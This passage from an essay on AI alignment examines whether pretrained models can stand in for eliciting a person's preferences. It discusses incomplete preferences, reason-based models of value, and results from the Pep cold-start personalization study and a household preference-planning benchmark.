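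Still, the argument probably works for an agent that can plan and commit itself this freely, but that isn't enough to support premise 3. Most people haven't made such commitments, so their actual preferences can still have gaps, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments that found them. Which ordering an agent would adopt also depends on the offers it expects and, for a committee, on how the members bargain. There is no particular reason to expect the same ordering from a construction that fills the gaps with whatever is typical in its training text.

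According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many decision theorists ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill the gaps without creating a contradiction. On this view, a construction that gets all of a person's actual preferences right still returns only one of many acceptable extensions. It could instead leave the gaps open by giving each outcome several scores. For example, the egg might score 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, the egg and a dollar 11 and 0, and the album 0 and 10. The egg and a dollar would then rank above the egg alone, because they score higher for money and no lower for sentiment. The album would rank neither above nor below the other two, because it scores lower for money but higher for sentiment.

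### Preferences and the reasons behind them

An ordering may also be the wrong thing to look for. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preference is a "thin" concept, because it captures that one option is better than another but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons, which involve richer concepts such as health, beauty and honesty. For example, two travellers may both prefer the train to the plane, one because of the emissions and the other because she is afraid of flying. If an airline introduces a plane without emissions, the first may switch to it and the second won't, but we couldn't predict this difference from their rankings of the old options, which are identical.

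Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another where she can, and then decides. Suppose someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may evaluate both options clearly but be unable to weigh freedom against security. She will still end up living in one of the two countries, and an observer could easily mistake that outcome for a preference.

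The best defence of utility functions is that they are compact, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this. A list of comparisons between whole possible futures would be enormous and give little guidance about futures not on it, whereas a function can score new cases. A utility function can also take reasons as its inputs. One with terms for emissions and fear of flying can predict what both travellers will do about the new plane. The example is therefore an objection only to utility functions that leave the reasons out.

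Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object that some values have no common scale, though they accept that people are usually willing to make trade-offs within narrow tasks. They also think many values are not simple features that a function could take as inputs. For instance, to judge whether an action was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. This second objection is a reason to use better inputs, but it doesn't settle whether the output should be a number.

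They also think that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People's preferences change over time and differ from one context to another, so it is unclear which of them a general-purpose assistant should satisfy. They would have it follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. These standards could settle some questions without data on any one user's preferences, such as whether the assistant may deceive her. But a good assistant would still have to find out whether she would rather take a late flight home or pay for a hotel, so elicitation remains necessary.

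Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that language models may have learned roughly what many evaluative concepts mean. If so, a pretrained model could supply the concepts for describing a person's preferences, and she would only have to say how much each concept matters to her.

### Pretrained knowledge as a prior

The strong form of premise 3 is that the pretrained model already contains the target's ordering, so nothing is needed from her. Earlier results count against this. ICM couldn't discover one reader's taste for poems about the sun, and the planner-reward theorems show that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't determine her goals without a normative assumption.

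A more modest claim is that pretrained knowledge provides a prior, which gives a probability to each ordering the person might have. Her answers then update these probabilities. Elicitation is still necessary, but it takes fewer questions.

Suppose a person has one of eight possible orderings. If all eight are equally likely, three yes-or-no questions will identify hers. If one has a 90% chance and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, asking first whether she has the common one lowers the average to about 1.3 questions. But a prior helps least with people whose orderings are unusual. Someone with a rare ordering now has to answer three or four questions, and a system that skips the questions and assumes the common ordering will be wrong about her.

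### Five questions and a population average

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prior of this kind on users the system had no information about. In their opening example, two people ask an assistant what to do about a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants fast relief before a race. The other is pregnant and doesn't know that she shouldn't take ibuprofen, so she won't mention her pregnancy unless the assistant asks.

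In their experiments, each task has 20 to 30 criteria that might matter to a user, such as tone or level of detail, and most users care about only two to four of them. The method, called Pep, has four steps:

1. Learn from other users' complete profiles how preferences on different criteria go together. In the version tested, the user's rating of criterion c is β_c·z plus noise, where z encodes her answers so far and β_c is a list of weights learned in advance.
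2. Ask the new user about the criterion whose answer should be most informative.
3. Update the predictions and ask again, up to five questions in total.
4. Predict her preferences on every criterion, including those she was never asked about, and give the predictions to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

GPT-4.1 also rated how well each answer fitted the user's true profile. In the table, 0 corresponds to an answer written without any information about her preferences, and 100 to one written with her full profile.

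| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Pep, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Pep averages 80.8, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but the population average is a better benchmark. This baseline assumes that everyone has the average person's preferences, so it needs no questions, and it still averages 75.5. Pep's five questions close only about a fifth of the remaining gap to 100.

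These results are good evidence that a prior can replace many questions, but this prior came from preference data, the complete profiles of other users. Pep's preference model has about 10,000 parameters and doesn't use a pretrained network. The prompted language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a written description of every criterion but no profiles, and it did far worse. A larger model might do better, though Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of frontier models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that fit the user less well than a generic answer.

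Most of the improvement over the population average came from the learned correlations. Without them, extra questions helped very little. The choice of questions mattered less. After five questions, Pep had closed 24% of the gap with well-chosen questions and 21% with random ones.

Bose and colleagues simulated the users, and they warn that real people would be noisier, less consistent and more likely to change their minds. The researchers also dropped any criterion that three or fewer users cared about, because they had too little data on it. Removing the rarest tastes probably makes a prior based on the population look better than it is.

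### Inferring a preference and being told it

The value of information about a particular person is easier to measure when the pretrained model stays the same. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues built Preference-based Planning, a benchmark of 290 household preferences. An agent gets records of three earlier episodes of a person's behaviour in a simulated building, then has to carry out a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene the way that person would want.

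The main experiments use 135 preferences about how to handle things and where to put them, such as keeping perishables in the fridge, and 80 about the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. The error is the number of actions someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's plan into the correct one. Correct plans average about 16 actions for the handling and placement preferences and 36 for the task-order preferences. GPT-5.5 read the episodes as text logs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video frames.

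| What the model had to work with | GPT-5.5, handling | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini, handling | Gemini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three episodes | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| The three episodes, with an instruction to state the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| The correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

When told the preference, both models planned the handling tasks almost perfectly but still made many errors on tasks where the order mattered. Long plans are therefore hard even for a model that has the right preference. The top row overstates how hard it is to infer the preference, because the prompt didn't mention preferences. Xu and colleagues report that just asking the model to work out the preference silently lowered the error substantially.

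They also measured how often the models named the right preference, with the three episodes and without them.

| Kind of preference | GPT-5.5, with → without | Gemini, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | 92% → 82% | 63% → 32% |
| Order | 78% → 19% | 52% → 14% |

Without any information about a person, GPT-5.5 could often guess how she would want things handled, presumably because most people do these things in similar ways, but it could rarely guess the order in which she would do her chores. Its overall accuracy was 85% when it was given preference data, in the form of three episodes of her own behaviour, and 50% when it wasn't. Its pretraining was the same in both conditions, so the episodes accounted for the difference of 35 percentage points.

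The benchmark is synthetic, and the agent always receives episodes relevant to the task. Xu and colleagues note that a real household robot would first have to find such episodes in its long-term memory. Gemini named 68% of the order preferences correctly when the new task took place in the same room as the episodes, but 52% in a new scene.

Neither study tests what happens when a person has no settled preference. Each task in the household benchmark has one correct preference, chosen by the researchers. Pep's users can say they have no preference on a criterion, but the method treats this as indifference. A patient torn between a frank prognosis and a gentle one might well give that answer, and the assistant would then treat the tone as unimportant to her.
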